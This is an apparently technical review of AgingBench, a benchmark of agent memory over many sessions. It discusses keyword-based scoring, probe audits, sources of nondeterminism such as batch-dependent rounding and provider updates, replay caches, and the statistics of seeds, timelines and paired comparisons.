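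However, whoever writes the rule has to anticipate what a correct reply looks like. In one task, the user asks for birthday present ideas for Quinn, and the rule checks whether the reply cites the gift budget of $50 to $75. An agent that suggests a $60 scarf without mentioning the range fails, while one that recites the range and then recommends something for $200 passes.

Rules about outdated information have a similar problem. In the first version's programming scenario, the agent's project moves its notes from a folder of files to a database in session 8, and the old folder's name then becomes a forbidden keyword. A reply that correctly explains the move by naming both the old folder and the database would contain that keyword.

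Numbers are easier to match than explanations, but a short number can appear in unrelated text. In the project scenario, a bare "73" is enough for one decision to count as preserved. The first version finds the agent's figure for a running total with a pattern that extracts a number from the reply. If the agent writes "309 − 87 − 68 = 154" and the pattern takes the first number, the correct answer is scored as off by 155.

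The first version has an optional check for paraphrases in the project scenario. If the keywords are absent, the software can score how similar the texts are in meaning and accept a score of at least 0.60. This could accept a decision that the memory states in other words. It could also accept a competitor, since a target of 85% test coverage and a report of 87% are deliberately close in meaning.

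These difficulties affect what a generator can usefully plant. Rules work best on names, dates and amounts, so the questions concentrate on those. A crude summary often drops such exact values first. In an illustration by Zhu and colleagues, a summary of the lifestyle user's profile keeps "severe food allergy" and "a budget" but loses "shellfish" and the amount. A test of exact values will therefore tend to show a larger loss than a test of whether the agent still understands its user's general situation. Whether exact values or general understanding matters more depends on the job, but for the allergy, the missing word matters more.

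Keyword matching cannot test some qualities, such as whether a travel plan was sensible or whether the agent should have asked a question before acting. Testing those would require a human or a model to judge the reply, or a simulation that tracks the effects of the agent's actions.

### Checking the questions and the scores

A fixed library lets its makers check the questions before an agent sees them. Zhu and colleagues report that none of the revised version's 3,131 probes leaked its answer. A question that contained its own answer, for example, would let an agent respond correctly without remembering the planted fact. A leak check is less useful for detecting lucky guesses. A model may guess the answer to a Count probe if the number is small, and an everyday fact may have only a few plausible values. Giving the questions to an agent with no memory would measure guessing directly. The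 first version includes this condition as a floor for the other scores.

The next check tested whether a strong model could answer the questions, and gpt-6-sol reached an accuracy of 0.990 when given the full history. This is good evidence that few questions are impossible and few keys are plainly wrong, because a model that understood the history would give answers that didn't match a wrong key. It also suggests that most of the six points gpt-6-luna lost with the full history at session 50 came from its own mistakes. But a model can also match the key by making the same mistake as the key's writers, or by guessing which of two readings of a question they had in mind.

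The same model, gpt-6-sol, also audited individual probes and flagged 100 of 2,667 (3.7%). As a reader, it answered only about 1% wrongly, so if the two checks covered similar probes, it must have given the expected answer to most of those it flagged. Some flags may concern harmless defects, and others may mark questions that are ambiguous to a careful auditor but easy to guess for a reader who has the whole history.

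The two checks are also less independent than they would be with two different models. A question that gpt-6-sol misunderstands in the same way each time will pass both. Estimating how many flaws the model misses requires a separate reader, such as a person who checks a random sample of the unflagged probes.

The choice of auditor could also affect the ranking of systems. Fixing the questions that one model finds unclear may produce a set that suits closely related models, and gpt-6-luna, one of the models under test, appears to be closely related to the auditor. Whether this happened cannot be determined from the published scores, but an audit by a model from another family would be a simple check.

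Zhu and colleagues used gpt-4o to re-check the scoring rule's decisions and reported error rates of 0.26% and 0.04%. These figures depend on gpt-4o detecting the errors, and a low average can hide a high error rate on one model. If one model often mentions the old value before the new one, and the rule misjudges such replies, nearly all of the rule's errors will be on that model.

So language models help write the library, audit it and check the scores, though none of them grades the replies during a test. This still has an advantage over using a model as the judge, because any mistake a model made in the library is a constant part of the benchmark, the same for every system, and other researchers can find and correct it.

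The remaining flaws are small compared with the benchmark's largest differences. For gpt-6-luna, full context beat simple retrieval by 32 percentage points at session 50, and no plausible way of handling the 3.7% of questions that are doubtful would reverse that. But gpt-6-luna beat gpt-4o-mini by only four points when both used simple retrieval, and flawed questions alone could account for a gap of that size if they favoured one model.

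## What a seed makes reproducible and what it leaves free

Two testers who run the same generator with the same seed get the same history. If both give that history to the same agent, their scores may still differ, because the seed controls only the program that writes the test. How much this matters depends on what the testers want to reproduce.

### Workloads, runs and conclusions

A seed works well when two testers only want to regenerate the workload, so that both use the same sessions, questions and answer key.

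Repeating a run, for example to check a surprising score, also requires the agent's replies to match, but the memory system and the model introduce variation that the seed doesn't control.

Researchers may also want to know whether a conclusion holds more widely, such as whether a memory system that beats another on the history of the user with the $309 dining budget also wins for other users. To find out, they have to change the seed. Repeating the run exactly would not help, because a system that won by luck on one history would win again on the same history.

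### The generator's code, libraries and settings

A program's random numbers come from a formula that turns the seed into a long fixed sequence. Each time the scenario generator makes a choice, it uses the next number. Suppose it chooses the user's dining budget first and a boycotted shop second. If a programmer adds a choice of favourite restaurant before both, the budget depends on the second number instead of the first, and every later choice shifts too. The same seed then produces a different workload. Updating a software library can have the same effect, for example if the new version shuffles lists by another method.

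The configuration matters as much as the seed. The first version of AgingBench has four preset levels of difficulty. The "light" preset plants one group of easily confused entries and gives 30% of sessions a task that depends on earlier ones. The "heavy" preset plants 12 groups and raises the share to 70%. Two runs with seed 7 may have little in common if one is light and the other heavy.

The revised version's byte-identical timelines depend on its frozen content library. Rerunning the language model that helped write the library would almost certainly produce different text, so anyone who wants to regenerate the workload needs the library file itself. If the benchmark's maintainers repair a flawed unit, the timeline containing it changes, so the library needs its own version number.

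A useful safeguard is a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. If two testers' workloads have the same checksum, the workloads are almost certainly identical, whatever software produced them.

### Memory software

Several of the memory systems in the revised version are separate software packages that their developers keep updating. An update might change the prompt that extracts facts from a conversation, so that the same conversation produces different memories. Zhu and colleagues pinned the versions by specifying exactly which release of each package to install.

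Some packages needed further changes. Mem0's prompts include a date, so Zhu and colleagues kept that date constant to prevent the text the model receives from changing slightly from day to day. They also turned off parallel retrieval in SimpleMem, because searches that run at the same time can finish in a different order each time.

MemoryOS answers the questions from a copy of its memory, because looking something up can change what the system stores. Without the copy, questions at session 8 could affect the answers at session 50, and adding a checkpoint in between could change every later score.

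These changes make the tested system slightly different from the one a user would install. That seems acceptable, at least for the date, since the real date has no meaning in a simulated history.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

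The model's random picks have a separate seed from the generator's. The first version of AgingBench sets both seeds when it runs its simpler agents, but the model's seed only works if the model runs inside the tester's own program. It has no effect on GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

The revised version uses temperature zero for ordinary models and a low reasoning effort for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero. Testers cannot turn off sampling randomness in those models.

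### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

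The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230 and round the result, 1,234, back to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

A model server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses an order of addition that is fast for that batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same request twice can therefore get slightly different probabilities, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one run that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and another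 run on the same question that gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

Researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives exactly the same result. When the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size is the main cause, at least in this setup. It also fits the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size and the hardware.

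A larger batch does not necessarily make a different reply more likely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in four kinds of batch. The reply changed only in the batch of 8, from the 58th token on. It matched the original in the batches of 32 and 128.

Many of these differences are harmless. For example, both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true. To find out how often the differences change a score, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit number format, with FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests.

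| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. If 12 results have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart.

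The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and an early difference can grow larger over their long chains of thought. Each answer also counts for more on a small test. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, while each of the 500 problems in MATH500 is worth 0.2. AgingBench's revised version has eight single-fact questions per timeline at each checkpoint. One changed answer moves that timeline's score by 12.5 points, but the average over 18 timelines by only 0.7.

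For current models, the typical effect size is less clear. *M-GATE* and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) both cite work by Atil and colleagues on repeated runs, but *M-GATE* reports shifts of "a few points" and *Stochastic CHAOS* reports double-digit percentages. Both could be right if one describes a typical case and the other an extreme one. *M-GATE* still recommends temperature zero because it confines the variation to places where the model's top options are nearly tied, whereas ordinary sampling can change any answer with a probability below one.

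Testers who run a model on their own machines can remove most of this variation, but the model then runs more slowly or uses more memory. In He's speed test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Testers who reach a model through a company's servers, as with the GPT and Claude models in AgingBench's revised version, can't use either method.

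### What memory does to small differences

All of these experiments measured single replies. An agent with memory reuses its own output, so a small difference in one session can affect all the later ones. If the summary after session 5 leaves out the $309 in one run and keeps it in another, the two runs have different memories from then on.

If each session's memory rewrite had a 2% chance of differing materially between two runs, the runs would differ at least once in 50 sessions about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). The 2% is made up for illustration, and the real rate probably depends heavily on the memory system. A system that stores conversations word for word doesn't use a model to write to memory, so its stored memory should be the same in every run and only its answers can vary. Summaries and self-managed notes should vary more between runs, so a single run is weaker evidence about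 systems that use them.

### Silent updates by the provider

Morph, a company that sells AI tools for code editing, says in its blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that providers update weights, infrastructure and settings without notice, so the setup can change between two runs. Some replies include a "system fingerprint", a code that should change when the provider's setup does. Morph adds that these codes change often. A new fingerprint is a weak signal because it may reflect a change that doesn't affect the answers.

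If a provider offers dated versions of a model, a tester can request one by name and record the date of every call. It also helps to alternate runs between the systems under comparison, so that a model update affects both. If a tester runs Mem0 in March and a summarising memory in April, an update in between could look like a difference between the memories.

### Hidden state in agent products

In the first version's tests of Claude Code and OpenHands, the seed fixes the tasks the agent receives but not what the agent does with them, such as which files it opens.

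Such products may also retain information between runs. Suppose a tester runs a history where the user's dining budget is $309, then another where it is $173. If the product saved a note about the first user outside the test folder, it may mention $309 in the second run. The error would look like interference aging, although the second history doesn't contain that figure. The results would also depend on the order of the runs, so the two timelines would no longer be independent.

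Zhu and colleagues guard against this by turning off automatic memory features, giving the agent a separate working folder, pinning the product's version, and logging each session. But they can see only what the agent writes to its folder, so a change in the product's internal searches or in the full text it sends to the model could go unnoticed.

They also state that the first version's reported spread excludes decoding randomness on the provider's side. Taken literally, this seems wrong if each seed gets one run, because any randomness the provider added is already part of that run's score. They may mean that they did not measure it separately. For instance, GPT-4o with the crude summarising prompt had an average error of 227 on running totals in the lifestyle scenario, with a standard deviation of 246 across seeds. Some of that spread comes from differences between the histories, and some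 may come from GPT-4o's own variation, but the published figures don't show how much. Running one seed several times would measure GPT-4o's variation. Repeating a seed and adding new seeds call for different statistics, which the next section covers.

### Replaying a run from a cache

The revised version instead makes its runs repeatable by caching every model reply under the complete request that produced it, including the prompt and settings. When someone reruns the test, the software looks up each request and returns the saved reply without contacting the model, so the run comes out exactly as before even if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model. Anyone else who wants to replay the run needs the saved replies as well as the code.

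A researcher can use a replay to find the session in which a fact disappeared, or to rescore every answer under a corrected rule without running the agent again. But a replay provides no new evidence about the agent. Ten replays give the same score even if the agent is inconsistent.

In one of AgingBench's case studies, gpt-4o-mini keeps a notebook for itself that holds 71 notes at session 20. After session 24, a single update deletes 86 notes and leaves five. The deleted notes include the one about VelvetEssence, the user's favourite cosmetics brand, and by session 50 the agent instead names a brand that the user's old roommate likes. A replay will delete the same 86 notes every time. Only a fresh run can show whether gpt-4o-mini regularly wipes its notebook or did so once by chance, which matters to someone choosing a memory system.

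To get fresh runs, the tester has to turn the cache off or store each repetition's replies separately. Otherwise the software will return the old replies.

A small change to the system can mix two versions of a model in one run. Suppose a tester rewords the summarising prompt from session 10 onward. The first nine sessions come from the cache, but later requests are new and go to the live model. If the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the run unintentionally combines the old model's early memories with the new model's later ones, much as a maintenance experiment would.

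Zhu and colleagues also archive the memory at each checkpoint. A researcher can load the memory from session 50 and ask the same questions 20 times with the cache off to measure how much the answers vary when the memory is fixed. Rebuilding the memory from the first session and comparing the results would show how much variation the writing step adds. The first experiment takes much less computation because it doesn't rerun the 50 sessions.

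### One name for two families of workloads

The two versions of AgingBench have the same name and overlap in their subject matter, but they generate different tests.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies a workload | Generator code, settings and seed | Generator code, content library, configuration and timeline |
| How to get another one of the same kind | Change the seed | Take another timeline |
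| What the reported spread covers | Seeds | Timelines |
| Main measure in the lifestyle scenario | Share of replies with a required value | Accuracy on fixed sets of questions |
| Scenario labelled S5 | An agent that manages its own files | A notebook of personal and project facts |

Both versions tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so "Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgingBench's lifestyle scenario" could refer to either. In the first version, the model's final score on this scenario was 0.57, in runs of eight to ten sessions. The revised version starts at 50 sessions and uses different questions, so comparing its results with the 0.57 would not show whether the model or its memory had improved.

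Reporting the seed doesn't resolve this, because a seed from the first version has no counterpart in the revised one. Even within the first version, a seed can mislead. With the generator off, as it is by default in the first release, three runs with three seeds would be three attempts at the same history, but a reader might well take them for three different users.

A result therefore needs a fuller record, along these lines:

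```
generator:      code version, content library version, on or off
configuration:  scenario, number of sessions, difficulty settings
workload:       seed or timeline number, checksum of the finished files
memory system:  package version, prompts, any settings changed for the test
model:          dated version, temperature or reasoning effort, dates of calls
repetition:     fresh run or replay from a cache
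```

The first three lines let another tester regenerate the workload. The next two describe the system in enough detail to attempt the run again, although a hosted model may answer differently. The last line keeps a reader from counting one run twice.

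## How many seeds are needed to tell two systems apart

Suppose one memory system correctly answers 62% of the questions about the history of the user with the $309 dining budget, and another answers 58%. The first system may be better, but the history may also happen to suit it, or it may have had a lucky run. Testing on more seeds helps to separate these explanations, and the number needed depends on how much each of them can change a score.

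### Four parts of a score

A simple statistical model treats the score of system s on workload w in run r as a sum of four parts:

score(s, w, r) = A(s) + D(w) + I(s, w) + E(s, w, r)

A is the system's average over all the workloads the generator could produce, which is what the tester wants to know. D is the workload's difficulty, or how much easier or harder it is than usual for every system. I is the interaction, or how well the workload suits this particular system. For instance, a history full of changing facts will hurt a memory that keeps every old value more than one that overwrites them. E is run noise, the variation between fresh runs of the same system on the same workload.

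D, I and E average out to zero over many workloads and runs. If the tester runs one system on W workloads, R times each, the variance of its average score is

(σ²_D + σ²_I) ÷ W + σ²_E ÷ (W × R)

where each σ is the standard deviation of one part. R appears only in the last term, because repeating a run on the same history changes neither the difficulty of that history nor how well it suits the system. A new workload brings a fresh draw of all three parts, so it reduces every term.

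Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 for difficulty, 0.10 for the interaction and 0.05 for run noise (invented values). The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the square root of the variance above. With ten runs in total, the standard error is 0.18 if all ten use the same history and 0.06 if each uses a different one.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) similarly separates the noise in ordinary benchmarks into "prediction noise", from variation in a model's answers, and "data noise", from the choice of questions. In one example, two deterministic models take the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test would give the same two-point lead every time. But a different set of 100 similar questions would typically change either score by about five points,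 so the lead is very little evidence that one model is better.

### How much identical runs differ

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, met this problem before language-model agents were common. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues reported difficulty reproducing baseline results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) drew many small sets of runs from a pool of 100 to see how different a published score might have been with other runs. Publications had used 5 to 20 runs, and some of their median scores were far from the expected medians. Even with 50 runs, the median was quite uncertain. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out the statistics for language-model tests.

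*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of run noise in agents. It covers three open models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that automated tests can check. Ten runs in each of 12 setups produced 60,000 attempts. Across setups, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

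Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference, and 36 runs for a one-point difference. They count a difference as detected if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For a ten-point difference their formula gives a single run, but the tester would need to know the standard deviation from another source, because one run can't be used to estimate it.

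All of these figures describe variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, the total standard error of one run is √(0.344 × 0.656 ÷ 500), or 2.1 points. Rerunning the same tasks any number of times would still leave a standard error of about 1.5 points, which comes from the choice of tasks.

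Scores on single tasks vary far more than averages over 500 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, describes an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A few such tasks can decide a small comparison. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks after a single run, and it led by 0.300 on one of those tasks.

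*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, found less variation. Over three complete runs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. The benchmark uses a language model as its judge, and when the judge scored one fixed set of attempts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. The paper concludes that neither source of noise changed the ranking. But the ranking came close to changing in the first round of judging, when Kimi 2.6 got 41.50% and GPT-5.4 got about 41.5%, a figure implied by its published mean and range.

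The size of run noise for an agent that rewrites its memory is still an open question. Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that keep the whole conversation and left memory compaction to future work. Compaction could well add noise, since differences between summaries carry forward. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. A low value for an aging test would mean that scores vary almost as much across repeated runs on one history as across runs on different histories.

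Measuring run noise requires complete reruns. Wang points out that results for individual questions usually give a far better estimate of this noise than a few total scores do. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the question-level estimate had about 500 times less variance. But this method assumes the noise affects each question independently. When one bad summary can spoil several answers at once, the question-level estimate will be too low.

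Reruns can also show where the variation starts. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a company's document-search system, lines up the records of repeated runs to find the step where they diverge. An aging test could make the same comparison using the memories archived at each checkpoint.

### Why ten checkpoints are not ten samples

The revised version of AgingBench has 18 timelines, each with eight questions about single facts, which the tester asks at ten checkpoints. That makes 1,440 answers for each combination of memory system and model. If the answers were independent, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points.

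Checkpoint results from the same timeline are far from independent. One timeline includes the user's library membership number, 46912. If a summary drops the number in session 12, the agent will probably get it wrong at every later checkpoint, so a single loss produces several wrong answers. A history that is unusually hard at session 30 is also probably still hard at session 35.

For m checkpoints with equal variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average is

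σ² × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ÷ m

With ten checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), this comes to 0.82σ², so the ten checkpoints carry about as much information about the average as 1.2 independent ones. A tester still needs all ten to draw the aging curve, but needs more histories to reduce the error. The simplest safe method is to reduce each timeline to one number, such as its final accuracy or its drop since session 8, and calculate the error from those numbers.

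### What three seeds can establish

For the first version's three-seed runs, Zhu and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation. A reader can turn these into a 95% confidence interval:

mean ± t × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation across seeds, n is the number of seeds, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks, to allow for the uncertainty in s. For three seeds, t is 4.30. Intervals calculated this way contain the true average in 95% of experiments if the seeds are independent draws from the workloads of interest and the scores are roughly normally distributed.

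| First-version result | Mean ± standard deviation | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, error on running totals | 227 ± 246 | 611 | −384 to 838 |
| Qwen3-14B, error on running totals | 64 ± 16 | 40 | 24 to 104 |
| Gemma 4 31B, project decisions preserved | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.775 to 0.825 |

An absolute error can't be negative, so the first interval includes impossible values, and the assumption that scores are normally distributed must be badly wrong here. Errors of 60, 112 and 509 would produce almost exactly these figures. In that case, reporting that two histories had ordinary errors and one had a very large error would be more informative than reporting the average.

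The number of seeds matters a great deal at this end of the scale:

| Seeds | Half-width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0.5 |

Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.40 ± 0.00 in the lifestyle scenario, for which the formula gives an interval of zero width. Scores in that scenario appear to move in steps of 0.1, so three seeds can easily agree by chance.

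The rows for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120B seem to understate the spread slightly because they divide the squared deviations by n, while the t-interval requires n − 1. On the notebook scenario, where scores move in steps of 0.2, Gemma 4 has 0.33 ± 0.19 and Llama-3.1-8B has 0.33 ± 0.23. Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give Gemma's result with n and Llama's with n − 1. No three scores in steps of 0.2 give Gemma's result with n − 1. The row for gpt-oss-120B has the same pattern. If Gemma's row does use n, its half-width in the table above should be about 0.03 instead of 0.025.

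Gemma's lead on project decisions is among the published results that hold up best. With the crude summarising prompt, its interval lies entirely above those of six of the other eight models. The exceptions are Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.59 ± 0.10) and Qwen3-8B (0.46 ± 0.15), whose intervals are wide enough to overlap Gemma's.

Two systems can still differ when their intervals overlap, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that the proper check is an interval for the difference between the two scores. For Gemma's lead over Haiku 4.5, this interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.46, which includes zero, so the lead remains in doubt. In the test of agent products, the intervals for GPT-4o-mini's final recall (0.15 ± 0.05) and GPT-5-mini's (0.58 ± 0.15) overlap, but the interval for the difference is about 0.10 to 0.76, so GPT-4o-mini does seem to be worse. Claude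 Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 (0.74 against 0.64) could still be chance.

The data don't support most of the ranking by error on running totals. GPT-4o has the highest average error of the nine models and Qwen3-14B the lowest, but GPT-4o's spread is so wide that even these two can't be separated. A few other pairs differ significantly at the 5% level when tested individually. But nine models make 36 pairs, so one or two would be expected to pass by chance even if all the models were equally good.

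In the comparison of summarising prompts, the careful prompt clearly raised the share of project decisions preserved for GPT-4o, from 0.50 ± 0.05 to 0.77 ± 0.04. Zhu and colleagues also say that a small model can do worse with the careful prompt, citing Qwen3-8B, which fell from 0.46 ± 0.15 to 0.30 ± 0.25. That drop is less than one standard error of the difference, so it does not support their claim.

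Some experiments used only two seeds, including the one in which a ledger of exact balances roughly halved the average error. In a further experiment, a controller switched the ledger on only after errors appeared and achieved 91% of the improvement from an always-on ledger. Both results are plausible, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the spread between seeds for either, and elsewhere the error on running totals varied more between seeds than any other measure.

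### Leaderboards and automatic checks

The public leaderboard for the first version of AgingBench (2026), on the benchmark's website, shows averages without spread. It lists Claude Haiku 4.5's error on running totals as 153, while the paper lists it as 100 ± 22. With three seeds, the paper's interval runs from 45 to 155, so chance could just about explain the difference, even though it moves the model from second place to fifth.

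Anyone who submits a result to AgingBench is supposed to use three seeds, but the benchmark also includes an optional automatic check that uses one. The check runs the research scenario whenever a programmer proposes a change to an agent, and blocks the change if the half-life is below five sessions. In the paper, Llama-3.1-8B has an average half-life of 5.8 sessions with a standard deviation of 2.3. If half-lives are roughly normally distributed, an agent with that average and standard deviation would fail the check more than a third of the time even if nothing about it had changed.

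### Running both systems on the same histories

A tester can make a comparison much sharper by giving both systems the same workloads and looking at the difference on each one. Here is an invented example with four histories:

| History | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

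A's average lead is 0.06. Each system's scores vary widely, so comparing the two averages as if they came from separate histories gives a standard error of 0.11, too large to distinguish the lead from zero. The four differences between the systems within each history hardly vary, so their average has a standard error of only 0.007, and the lead is clearly distinguishable from zero.

In the statistical model, the difficulty D is the same for both systems and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The interaction and the run noise remain. In general, the variance of the average difference over n shared workloads is

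(s²_A + s²_B − 2 × ρ × s_A × s_B) ÷ n

where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores. Wang works out what this is worth on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, two models must differ by about 11 points to pass the 5% test with one unpaired run each. Pairing reduces that to about 8 points, and pairing together with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

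Pairing could help with one comparison in the revised version of AgingBench. Naive RAG, which searches the raw conversations, has an interference loss of 0.37 ± 0.19 with gpt-4o-mini, and HippoRAG 2, a more elaborate search system, has 0.30 ± 0.16, both over 18 timelines. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is √((0.19² + 0.16²) ÷ 18), or 0.059, so the gap of 0.07 is about 1.2 standard errors. If the correlation between the two systems' losses across timelines were 0.8, pairing would reduce the standard error to 0.027. The gap would then be about 2.6 standard errors, which passes the 5% test.

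That correlation is assumed for illustration. A reader can't calculate the real one from the published table, which gives each system's spread separately, but could calculate it from the results for individual timelines. The correlation would have to be about 0.7 or higher for the gap to pass. That is hard to achieve with eight facts per timeline, because the two systems would have to fail on largely the same facts.

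Pairing can also widen an interval. If two systems have opposite weaknesses, one does well on the histories where the other does badly, so their scores are negatively correlated. The wider interval is the correct one, because the measured difference between the systems depends more on the choice of histories than an unpaired analysis assumes.

The maintenance loss in the revised version already uses paired runs. When Zhu and colleagues replaced gpt-6-luna with gpt-4o-mini partway through, an agent that manages its own notes lost an extra 0.18 ± 0.25 of its stored facts. The standard deviation is larger than the mean, but the standard error over 18 timelines is only 0.06, which gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.30. The summarising memory had a larger average loss, 0.24 ± 0.50, but that estimate is less certain, with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.49.

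The standard deviation still matters to anyone who plans to use such an agent, because each user experiences one history rather than the average of 18. With a standard deviation of 0.50, some users would lose most of their stored facts after the replacement and others would lose none, however precisely the average is measured.

The largest differences in the revised version are clear even without pairing. With gpt-4o-mini, MemoryOS lost none of the stored facts, but it gave outdated values for 0.87 ± 0.17 of the changed ones. The "Consolidating" memory, which repeatedly rewrites its contents within a fixed budget, lost 0.88 ± 0.24 of the facts but gave outdated values for only 0.19 ± 0.21. Both gaps between the two systems are more than ten standard errors wide, which firmly supports the conclusion of Zhu and colleagues that no memory system is best on every mechanism.

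### From seeds to timelines

The revised version measures spread across timelines because its generator makes no random draws that a new seed could change. It has 116 timelines, 17 to 20 for each of the six scenarios. The main experiments use three per scenario, or two for Claude Haiku 4.5.

No two timelines share planted content, which in one respect makes them better samples than the first version's seeds, but they do share background conversations. If a background chat about meal planning confuses a particular memory system, the error will appear in every timeline that includes the chat. The spread between timelines will not reveal the error, because it shifts them all in the same direction. In the statistical model, this shared error is an extra term that does not shrink as W grows, even with all 116 timelines. Giving timelines different background conversations would turn it into ordinary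 variation that more timelines could average out.

Timelines from the same scenario are probably not independent. Three about a user's budgets and diet, for example, probably resemble each other more than they resemble timelines about a software project. If the correlation within a scenario were 0.3, the 18 timelines would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Miller recommends a correction for such clusters. A tester who wants conclusions about scenarios that nobody has written yet should go further and average the results within each scenario first, which leaves six numbers, one per scenario.

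The error could also be too large. If a tester cares only about these six scenarios, the differences between them are not a source of uncertainty, because every system faces the same six. The published standard deviations include those differences, but calculating the spread within each scenario and then combining the six results would remove them.

Much of the spread may simply come from testing only eight facts per timeline. Naive RAG loses 37% of its answers between session 8 and session 50. If every fact in every timeline had the same 37% chance of going from right to wrong, eight facts per timeline would produce a standard deviation of √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 8), or 0.17. The measured values are 0.19 with gpt-4o-mini and 0.15 with gpt-6-luna. So the timelines may hardly differ in difficulty on this measure, and asking more questions on each would reduce the error with little extra work. The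 published question counts suggest that each timeline contains about 12 such facts. Asking about all of them would reduce the expected standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.14.

### Deciding where to spend the runs

Testing one combination of memory system and model on all 18 timelines costs $1 to $18 in the revised version, or roughly 6 cents to $1 per timeline. In the first version, one seed of the lifestyle scenario cost about $0.48 with GPT-4o, so 18 seeds would have cost under $9. If the standard deviation had stayed at 246, 18 seeds would have cut the half-width on GPT-4o's running totals from 611 to about 122.

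At these prices, new histories are nearly always a better purchase than repeated runs. For a paired comparison, the number of runs per history that gives the smallest error for a given budget is

R = √((cost of a new history ÷ cost of a run) × (σ²_E ÷ σ²_I))

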